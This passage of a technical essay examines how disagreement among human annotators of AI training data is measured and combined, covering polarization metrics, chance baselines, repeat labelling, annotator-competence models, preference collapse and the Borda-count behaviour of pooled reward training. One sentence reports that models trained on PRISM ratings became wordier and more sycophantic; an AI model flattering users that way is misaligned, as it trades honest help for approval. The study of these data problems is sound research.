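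The formula and the paper's explanation of it have opposite signs. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos write that a positive value means a group is less split internally than random groups, and that a negative value means its members disagree among themselves. But if a group is less split, P_group is smaller than P_random, so the formula gives a negative number. An example in the *Usage Examples* for their software, apunim, confirms this. Two groups rate two comments, one group always near the bottom of the scale and the other near the top. Each group's ratings have a single peak, so the polarization is clearly between the groups, and the software returns −1.35 and −1.78. apunim's *Module Documentation* also gets the sign wrong, describing positive values as increased polarization due to group differences.

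The example also contradicts the paper's claim that apunim lies between −1 and 1. If a group has no internal split, the formula becomes −P_random/(1 − P_random), which is below −1 whenever P_random is above 0.5.

The bloc dataset is a useful check on both group measures. nDFU is always 0 when there are only two neighbouring labels, so suppose the form also had an "unsure" option between yes and no that nobody chose. The table divides the twenty annotators into two groups of ten in three ways.

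| Each group contains | Labels that contradict their own group's majority | Akhtar index | apunim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people from one bloc | 0 of 200 | 1 | −2.76 |
| Seven from one bloc, three from the other | 60 of 200 | 0.16 | −1.15 |
| Five from each bloc | 100 of 200 | 0 | +1 |

### Results by group

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied apunim to four datasets. Kumar has 106,035 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, and they used a sample of 20,000 comments. Sap has 626 comments, each rated for hate speech by five or six people. The other two are the parts of DICES with 990 and 350 chatbot conversations, for which they used only the question about bias. The table lists some of their statistically significant results, with the signs interpreted according to the formula.

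| Dataset | Less split than random groups | More split than random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sap | Black annotators (−0.30), women (−0.18) | White annotators (0.14), men (0.09) |
| Kumar | Religion not important (−0.08), not parents (−0.07) | Religion very important (0.05), parents (0.05) |
| DICES-990 | Latino (−0.13), white (−0.12), high school or less (−0.08) | African American (0.09), Generation Z (0.06) |
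| DICES-350 | African American (−0.04) | Asian (0.07) |

Two of the paper's main conclusions are therefore backwards. It concludes that very religious annotators agree with each other and disagree with everyone else, while irreligious ones disagree among themselves. The Kumar results show the opposite pattern, though the effects are small. The paper also concludes that less educated annotators are more subjective, but raters with a high-school education or less agreed with each other more than random groups did in DICES-990, as did people in Kumar who had attended college without getting a degree (−0.03).

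The third conclusion is that race or ethnicity is the strongest and most consistent source of polarization. Every dataset has a significant result for at least one ethnic group, but the direction varies between datasets. Black annotators are more united than random groups in Sap and DICES-350 and more split in DICES-990. White annotators are more split in Sap and more united in DICES-990 and Kumar. The datasets differ in their questions and in where the annotators live, so some variation is natural, but the results don't support a general statement about how any ethnic group labels.

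The figures also need to be checked for inconsistencies before anyone relies on them. The text gives a score of −0.09 to transgender annotators, while the table gives it to annotators who are not transgender. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos have also published two sets of results for Sap. Men and women have similar scores in both, but white annotators score 0.14 in one and 0.0004 in the other.

The description of DICES also swaps the rows for DICES-350 and DICES-990 and mislabels ratings as comments. It lists DICES-350 as 72,103 comments with 70 to 76 annotators each, and DICES-990 as 43,050 comments with 123 annotators each. But Aroyo and colleagues report 123 raters for each conversation in DICES-350, and 350 × 123 is 43,050.

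The swap does not seem to have affected the results, because the number of ratings behind each score fits the correct dataset. In DICES-350, the score for Asian raters uses 8,138 ratings and the score for Black raters uses 9,077, which match 26 and 29 raters each rating 313 conversations. But the apunim scores include raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their removal left 21 Asian and 23 Black raters. These are the only two ethnic groups with significant results in DICES-350.

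### What the significance test compares

To compute a p-value, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also calculate apunim for each random division and use a t-test to check whether the real group's value differs from the random average. The software uses 100 random divisions by default and adjusts the p-values for the number of groups. When data are scarce, the test can fail to find a significant difference even between completely opposed groups. In the documentation's example of total opposition, with only two comments and three ratings per group, the p-values are 0.11 and 0.13.

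With more items the test becomes too lenient, because it shuffles ratings rather than people. The software takes each rating with its group and comment but not its annotator, so it has to draw new random groups for every item. A real group consists of the same people, whose personal habits carry over from item to item.

The bloc dataset shows how large the error can be. Suppose an analyst picks ten of the twenty people at random and treats them as a group. There is a 34% chance that the group contains five people from each bloc, which gives an apunim of +1, as in the last row of the earlier table. Random groups redrawn for each of the ten items have an average apunim of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the test would find this group's value highly significant. Including groups with uneven splits, about half of all randomly picked groups would be significant at the 5% level. A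 sound test would keep each person's labels together and shuffle the group memberships among people. The problem is most serious where the same people rate every item, as in DICES-350, so the p-values reported for that dataset are weak evidence about Asian or African American raters in general.

### Inherent polarization and the number of annotators

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report what they call inherent polarization, which no grouping of the annotators explains. They suggest it could come from the task, the instructions or chance. Taken literally, it cannot exist on a single item, because an analyst can always group the annotators by the rating they gave, and every group then has a single peak. The idea makes more sense as the polarization that remains, on average, inside random groups.

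Much of that remainder is probably due to chance. The pattern appears only in the datasets with about five ratings per comment, and so few ratings often leave gaps in the distribution. If five people rate an item from 1 to 5 and every rating is equally likely, 65% of items will have an nDFU above zero.

To find out how many annotators apunim needs, the team drew random samples of annotators for each item, starting with three, and measured how much the average within-group nDFU varied over 30 draws. The variation fell quickly at first and hardly at all beyond about twenty annotators. Twenty per item is therefore a reasonable target for stable estimates, but the results for Kumar and Sap come from only five or six, and the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have only three or four for most items. Even twenty may be too few to compare several groups, since dividing them evenly among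 five ethnic groups leaves four people in each. A larger sample also would not correct the test's use of shuffled ratings.

### What a demographic label misses

Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly. The more closely a category matches the camps, the better a proxy it is. In the second row of the bloc table, each group has seven people from one bloc and three from the other. The groups clearly differ: 70% of one and 30% of the other say yes to a typical item, and apunim is strongly negative. But a developer who assigned every annotator the majority view of their group would get 60 of the 200 labels wrong, about as many errors as with the best two answer sheets in the coin-flip dataset, which has no camps.

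In the third row, by contrast, the groups give identical overall answers on every item, so comparing group averages shows no difference, even though the annotators are as polarized as possible. A null result for gender, age and ethnicity rules out only a division along those lines. Annotators may still divide over how much risk a chatbot should take or how long its answers should be, and few projects record anything that would predict these preferences.

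Which group appears most united can also depend on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues studied the 104 DICES-350 raters who passed the quality checks. Using inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance, they found significantly more agreement among Latine raters than in other groups. When they used entropy or the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. The two results are compatible because the prevalence problem can give a group low entropy and low reliability at once.

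Grouping annotators by several traits at once can leave few people in each group. Aroyo and colleagues planned DICES-350 around twelve combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups, with about ten raters for each. If ten people represent all young Black Americans, two unusual individuals can change the result. Aroyo and colleagues call the breakdown a simplified representation of the population and give ease of recruitment as one reason for it.

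The case for using demographic groups is stronger when the content concerns the group itself. Akhtar and colleagues asked migrants and people of other backgrounds to label tweets about Brexit for hate speech and stereotypes, because the targets of abuse may recognize things that others miss. The developer can state this reason for using the group in advance. Migrants can still disagree about what is hateful, and replacing their individual labels with one group label would hide that disagreement, just as a majority vote over all annotators does.

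With preference data, it is safer to look for camps in the labels first and then check whether any recorded trait predicts who belongs to them. This requires many items judged by the same people. DICES-350 has this overlap, but PRISM and HelpSteer2 mostly do not. Without it, an analyst may only be able to compare groups known in advance, and should report the full label distribution within each group as well as its average.

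## Checking whether measured disagreement is real

Three to five annotators give only a rough estimate of what a larger population thinks. If the population is evenly divided between two responses, four annotators will all choose the same one 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), and the item will look uncontroversial. A 3–1 split is also weak evidence of how divided the population is, because four annotators split 3–1 in favour of response A 25% of the time when opinion is even and 29% of the time when nine in ten people prefer A.

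Chance can also make ratings look as if they came from separate groups. Suppose 5% of people would rate a response 1, 20% would rate it 2, 50% 3, 20% 4 and 5% 5. This distribution has a single peak, but if four people are chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that nobody picks some rating between their lowest and highest, as in 2, 2, 4, 4.

| Annotators per item | Evenly divided population looks unanimous | Single-peaked population shows a gap | Average entropy when the true value is 1 bit |
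|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 24% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.92 |

The 2026 count that found separated clusters on 28% of HelpSteer2's responses should therefore be compared with the rate expected by chance, though its definition of separate clusters may require more than a gap of one unused rating. Having more annotators per item helps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their polarization estimates stabilized at about twenty annotators per item, but few datasets have that many.

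### Correcting entropy

The last column of the table shows how far entropy estimates from small samples fall below the true value. When opinion is evenly divided, any error in the sample's label shares makes the labels look more predictable than they are. With more than two possible labels, a small sample also misses the rare ones.

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five people judged whether a statement followed from a text and whether it followed from an image. Leaving out one of the five votes lowered the average entropy from 0.468 to 0.430 for texts and from 0.538 to 0.495 for images, even though the other four votes stayed the same.

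A common remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds

(m − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

where n is the number of annotators and m is the number of different labels they used. For four annotators and two labels, the addition is 0.18 bits. A 3–1 split rises from 0.81 to 0.99 bits, a 2–2 split rises to an impossible 1.18, and a unanimous item stays at 0. The correction is therefore suitable only for averages over many items. If every item divides the population evenly, it raises the average for four annotators from 0.78 to 0.94.

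The pairwise disagreement rate needs no correction for the number of annotators. In an evenly divided population it averages 0.5 whether an item has three annotators or thirty, so it is safer than entropy for comparing datasets with different numbers of annotators. To compare entropies, an analyst can draw the same number of labels per item from each dataset.

### A chance baseline for split ratings

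The following procedure estimates how many gaps chance would produce in a dataset with the same amount of disagreement but no separate groups. It also works for nDFU.

1. Choose the measure, the rating categories and any threshold before looking at the results.
2. Calculate the share of items whose ratings have a gap.
3. Build a null model, meaning a model of how the data would look if every item had a single peak of opinion. Give each item a center, add a random bell-curve deviation for each annotator, and round to the nearest rating. Redraw any deviation that falls off the scale.
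4. Adjust the centers and the size of the deviations until the simulated data match the real data on the average rating, the variance of the items' averages, and the average gap between two annotators on the same item.
5. Simulate 1,000 datasets with the real number of ratings per item, and calculate the share of items with gaps in each. The average of these shares is the baseline.
6. Subtract the baseline from the real share. If fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets reach the real share, chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole of it.
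7. For a bootstrap interval, draw items at random from the real dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Recalculate the excess over the baseline, repeat 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses with four ratings each have a gap, and the null model gives every response the single-peaked distribution from the earlier example. Chance then produces about 224 gaps, and 95% of the simulated datasets have between 198 and 250, so chance does not explain all 300. But the excess is only 7.6 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval of about 5 to 10, and we can't tell from the ratings which of the 300 responses account for it.

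The bootstrap in step 7 resamples items but treats the annotators as fixed. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) also resamples items, 1,000 times, to get intervals for its scores of AI systems. These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of items, but a few unusual annotators can affect it just as much. Three of the 21 annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder* were also its authors, and excluding them shrank the difference in entropy between images and texts from 0.070 to 0.002. When the same annotators judge many items, the analyst should resample annotators as well, keeping each one's labels together.

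### What annotators disagree about

After ruling out sampling error as the whole explanation, the analyst still has to find out why annotators differ. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They called a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, they treated a 1-point difference between an annotator's ratings of the two responses as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a strong one.

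By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverge. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

Mistakes alone could produce this much disagreement. If annotators all agree on the better response but each clicks on the wrong one 10% of the time, four annotators will disagree on 34% of pairs, and three on 27%. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of diverging pairs and recorded what might have caused each disagreement.

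| Possible cause | What people may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
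| Errors | Whether a response has a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether safety justifies a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model was right to call the task impossible | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement on one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotator error.

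The table is good evidence that people had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that these differences caused the disagreements. The coders inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, and their list has no category for careless annotation. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, the coders could easily have attributed the resulting disagreement to verbosity. The study also has no comparison group of pairs on which annotators agreed. If responses differ in length just as often in those pairs, length explains much less of the disagreement than the table suggests.

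The coders did not always agree with each other either. Three authors independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. They had developed their list of causes on 100 pairs from each dataset, and with a sample of that size, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

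### Separating carelessness, ambiguity and conflict

Annotators can disagree because they were careless, the prompt was ambiguous, their preferences change from day to day, or they have stable preferences that conflict. All four causes can produce the same label distribution, but asking the annotators further questions should give different results for each.

| Source of disagreement | Ask the same person again | Clarify the prompt | Ask for a reason |
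|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers often change | Little effect | Reasons are missing or do not fit the responses |
| Ambiguity | Answers may change with the reading | People converge | Reasons reveal different readings |
| Unstable preference | Answers often change | Little effect | People can give good reasons for either choice |
| Settled conflict | Answers stay the same | Little effect | People describe the responses alike but value different things |

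One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' study is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response, the model introduces itself as a reliable database server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. A developer could add "Reply only with what the terminal would print" and show the two versions of the prompt to separate, randomly chosen groups of annotators. If annotators largely agree when shown the clearer version, the original disagreement was mostly about what the user wanted.

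Annotators' reasons can help identify careless labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes earlier work in which Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected and evaluated annotators' explanations to separate mistakes from valid disagreement. Their method was for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Taste matters less in that task than in choosing between two chatbot replies.

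However, people may be able to explain a choice they never made, so a fluent reason doesn't prove that an annotator already had a preference. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice and then ask about it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to detect such swaps in preference data.

### Asking the same person again

Repeat labels can settle a question that a single round leaves open: whether a 7–3 split comes from two firm camps or from a mild preference that everyone shares. Let p_i be the probability that person i chooses response A each time the pair comes up. That person gives two different answers with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Two different people disagree, on average, with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of all the p_i. Subtracting one from the other gives

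disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 Var(p_i).

The variance on the right measures how much people's lasting preferences differ. In a population split into two groups with fixed preferences, p_i is 1 for 70% of people and 0 for the rest. Two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time, and nobody disagrees with themselves. If everyone instead has a p_i of 0.7, people disagree with each other and with themselves 42% of the time, and the variance is 0.

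Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, measured both rates. They had bilingual speakers of German and English label 96 texts as hateful or not, then relabel them at least two weeks later. Half of the texts appeared in the other language the second time, but the change of language did not make the labels less stable. They analyzed only the labels from the 22 people who passed every attention check.

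These annotators gave the same label twice 74.5% of the time, and two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time, so they disagreed with themselves 25.5% of the time and with each other 35.8% of the time. By the formula, about 70% of the disagreement between annotators would have appeared even if one person had given both labels. For the Slovenian tweets described earlier, that share is about half, calculated from the alphas within and between annotators.

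One annotator repeated only 20% of their labels, far below what guessing between two options would give, so this person probably mixed up the labels in one of the rounds. The other 21 annotators repeated 77% of theirs on average. Majority votes were more stable, with 88.4% staying the same. Individuals' inconsistencies partly cancel out when labels are combined, but they remain in any measure of how much people disagree.

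For each text, Abercrombie and colleagues also plotted agreement between people against people's agreement with their own earlier labels. Both are high for straightforward texts and low for ambiguous or difficult ones. When people repeat their own labels but disagree with each other, the text is subjective. A text's exact position on the plot is uncertain because each person labelled it only twice.

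There is less evidence on choices between chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Strong preferences are probably more stable, but with so few repeats, this difference could easily be due to chance. Some changes may also have been from a slight preference to a tie, which is a much smaller change than a reversal.

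Judgments that depend less on taste may be more consistent when people repeat them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Of 24 repeated overall ratings, 16 stayed the same and eight changed by one point, an average change of 0.33 points.

About 320 repeat judgments, spread over many annotators, are enough to estimate self-disagreement to within roughly 5 percentage points. In a dataset the size of MultiPref, that would add less than 1% to the number of labels. The interval between rounds also affects the estimate. Abercrombie and colleagues note that most published studies repeat items in the same session, when annotators may remember their first answer. But after several months, some people will really have changed their minds.

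When many annotators label many of the same items, a statistical model can separate some of these sources without repeat labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into item difficulty, lasting tendencies of individual annotators, and consistent relations between annotators. In its case study, item difficulty was not the main source of variation.

### Estimating who is careless

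Developers often estimate competence by comparing each annotator with the others. MACE, a standard model for this, assumes that every item has one true label and that an annotator either gives that label or "spams", choosing by personal habit regardless of the item.

Assuming that each item has one true label is unfair to careful people with minority views. Suppose such a person disagrees with the majority on 20% of yes-or-no items. Random guesses are right half the time, so a model that makes this assumption could mistake this person for someone who guesses on 40% of the items.

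NUTMEG, the model that Ivey and colleagues built, allows a different true label for each group of annotators. It assumes that every label arises in this way:

1. Each group has its own true label for the item.
2. The annotator pays attention with probability θ, which measures that person's competence.
3. An attentive annotator gives the group's true label.
4. An inattentive one picks a label according to personal habit.

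The model then estimates the groups' true labels and each person's θ from the observed labels. If several members of a group dissent from the majority on the same items, NUTMEG can treat this as the group's view. If the dissent is scattered, the model lowers its estimate of the dissenters' competence.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of the items, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. The test favoured NUTMEG, though, because the simulated annotators followed its assumptions exactly.

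Recovering a small group's view still takes many labels. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's view with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of annotators, but fifteen were too few when it made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated the proportion of divisive items when it was very low and underestimated it when it was very high.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data by training classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's label distribution better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw annotations. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, and the team suggests that opinions about offensiveness did not follow the recorded groups.

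That result points to NUTMEG's main weakness, which is its assumption that all attentive members of a group agree. If annotators split into two camps that don't match the recorded groups, NUTMEG can misclassify one camp's sincere labels as spam. Camps found from the labels themselves could replace the demographic groups, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

Bonagiri and colleagues describe each annotator in more detail with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the annotator assigns each label at each true level of quality. This can distinguish a consistently strict annotator from an erratic one. But the method also assumes that each item has one true level of quality, which suits judgments of factual accuracy better than judgments of taste.

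### Do labels express stable preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that developers are trying to combine preferences without first checking that they exist. They draw on survey research from the 1960s by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when he asked them the same political questions months apart. He called these answers non-attitudes. Annotators may likewise give a rating only because the task requires one, or form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice.

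In their most striking example, from PRISM, one person scored identical replies to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. On three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

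The overall rates are less convincing. In PRISM, the team looked at 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to similar items, and counted 136 (19.9%) as inconsistent because the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. Nearly all the others were different answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to rate differently.

In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same. The team judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, but it did not report how many identical items people had scored consistently, so the 44 cases do not give a rate of inconsistency. The setting could also have affected the scores, because Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM's participants several responses at once, and a greeting may deserve a lower score beside a warmer one. After the first turn, both responses came from the same model, so some identical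 replies may have appeared side by side, and those would not test whether scores were stable over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to a random baseline for that person. Prompts on one theme can differ in harm, so people may be classed as inconsistent for distinguishing mild requests from severe ones. The inconsistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing lenient people will change verdicts even if their leniency is a stable and sincere view.

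The best reply to the general objection is that a preference can be real even if it is unstable. Someone who chooses the short answer four times in five clearly leans towards short answers, even though they will contradict themselves on 32% of repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct on the spot, but not for non-attitudes.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, supports the reply. Two years after the original study, 530 participants were invited back to talk to several models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred models trained on the PRISM ratings to a generic model, so the ratings must have captured some lasting preferences. However, training a model on each person's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's ratings together. The trained models were also wordier and more sycophantic,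 so some of the lasting preferences may have been for length and flattery.

The objection is therefore more serious for measuring disagreement than for training on average preferences. Averaging can reveal a shared preference even when individual judgments are very noisy, but the same noise makes people look more divided than they are.

### When people would accept either response

A forced choice can also make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. Annotators who like two responses equally may split 5–5, just as they would if half strongly preferred one response and half strongly preferred the other.

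In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that forced choices hide agreement of this kind. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark responses as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three participants judged each set. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each approved by two or more people. A system that kept only the most popular response would discard the other approved ones.

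Chance alone would produce almost the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person independently had a 65% chance of approving each response, a majority would approve two or more responses on about 80% of prompts. Everyone would approve two or more on about 18%, close to the 21.5% that Chua and colleagues found. The pattern is therefore no evidence that people had converged on particular responses, because it follows from their accepting most of what they saw.

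In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three responses. This matters for preference data because a forced choice would have recorded one winner and hidden the participant's approval of another response. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a similar pattern in comparisons of research ideas. When ties were allowed, human judges gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time.

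However, people can find both responses acceptable and still firmly prefer one. All ten people in the necklace example might accept either answer, while seven still want the longer one. A developer who knew only that both were acceptable would have no reason to give those seven the longer answer. People also use a tie option less often than the acceptance figures might suggest. The study of personal memory let participants rate two answers as about the same, and they did so in only 18% of the judgments that passed quality checks.

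Zhang and colleagues' definition of diverging pairs already excludes pairs where every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference. But a strong preference for one response does not show whether the annotator would have accepted the other. The simplest solution is to have annotators choose a response and then mark whether they would also have accepted the other. A 5–5 split is much more serious if each half rejects the other's choice than if all ten would accept either response.

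## Combining labels when annotators are split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, and the split remains after every check for chance and carelessness. Training on the pooled labels gives A a reward 0.405 higher than B's, whether every annotator picks A six times in ten or 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B.

Suppose many prompts pose this choice, say between a detailed answer and a brief one, and the chatbot always gives the majority's answer. In a population of waverers, each person gets the answer they want about 60% of the time. In a population with fixed camps, 60% of people always get the answer they want and 40% never do.

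A trained chatbot almost always picks the majority's answer. If both responses were equally likely before training and the Kullback–Leibler penalty τ is 0.1, a lead of 0.405 for A becomes odds of about 58 to 1, so the chatbot picks A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often people get the answer they want if the chatbot always follows the majority, and under three other policies.

| What the chatbot does | Waverers | Camp of 60% | Camp of 40% | Average over both camps |
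|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Gives each answer in proportion to its support | 52% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Asks each person once and remembers | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When annotators waver, following the majority beats every other policy in the table. Asking them what they prefer does worse because the chatbot then treats a passing mood as a lasting preference. When annotators fall into fixed camps, asking is by far the best policy, and a developer who can't ask has to choose between a higher average and a larger share for the minority. A developer therefore needs repeat labels, or the same annotators on many items, to tell the two cases apart before choosing a policy.

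### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a chatbot never gives the response the minority prefers. Their simplest example is a 51–49 split. A language model that maximizes its reward without any penalty always gives the majority's response, however small the majority's lead.

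The penalty prevents total collapse, but it also biases the chatbot toward the original language model's behavior, even if the reward model is perfect. With τ = 1 and a 60–40 split, a model that originally gave A four times as often as B ends up giving A six times as often as B, or 86% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 60–40 split exactly. They tested a version restricted to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between the chatbot's choices and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one language model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another. The method works as designed, but the test did not measure whether users were happier. In the table, proportional answers lower average satisfaction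 from 60% to 52% in both populations, with a compensating benefit only in the population with fixed camps.

### Pooled training as a Borda count

When there are more than two responses, pooled training can also fail to rank the majority's favorite first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of the other responses that each one beats, averaged over annotators.

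The reason lies in how the fitting ends. The Bradley–Terry loss reaches its minimum when no change to any single reward can lower it, which requires that for every response a

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The right side is a's total share of wins against the other responses, and the left side is the total that the fitted rewards predict. Since the left side grows with r_a, responses with more wins get higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any reward to any response.

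Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But A's Borda count is 0.6, while B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so training favours B.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, since A wins every head-to-head vote. When annotators are split into two camps, it may be an advantage, because B is everyone's first or second choice. The more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on C. If the developer leaves C out of the pool, A leads B by 0.405, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

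Annotators can exploit this dependence. If the 60% dishonestly rank C above B, the Borda counts become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A, their favorite, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives annotators who want to influence the model a reason to misreport their preferences.

In practice, each response usually appears in very few comparisons, and the network estimates the rest from similar texts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result therefore indicates the direction of the error but not its size.

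### When the minority cares more

Choices also don't show how much people care. Suppose the 60% who prefer A would gain only 0.1 units of utility from getting A instead of B, while the 40% who prefer B would lose a full unit. Switching from B to A changes average utility by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, so B is better on average. But if everyone picks their favorite every time, pooled training still scores A 0.405 higher than B.

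Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users and seriously harms the students who need the money.

Noisy choices can help by revealing how strong people's preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so people with a mild preference often pick the other response. In the example with gaps of 0.1 and 1, the 60% who prefer A choose it only 52% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B choose A 27% of the time. A gets about 42% of all votes and loses. If people choose more decisively, the information about preference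 strength disappears. A wins again when every gap counts about 16 times as much in the formula.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained chatbot's average utility. Their bounds depend on β, the number that multiplies the utility gaps in each person's Bradley–Terry model. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Standard training has a distortion of at least roughly β without a penalty, and with a penalty the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes, achieves about β/2. These are worst cases, not measurements on real data. When there are only two responses, Nash learning also favours whichever gets more votes.

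Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, show which response has the highest average utility. Average ratings can, but only if a 3-point gap represents the same difference in utility for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. According to *MixDPO* (2026), most methods for diverse preferences assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

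### Soft labels

Soft labels require several votes per item but no record of who cast them. The best recent evidence for them comes from classification. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% in judging whether one statement follows from another, and made little difference on politeness and on ambiguous photographs.

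The predicted label distributions also came closer to the annotators' own. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of 32% in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their detailed results show improvements of 32% for the photographs and 13% and 16% for the two text datasets, which average 20%.

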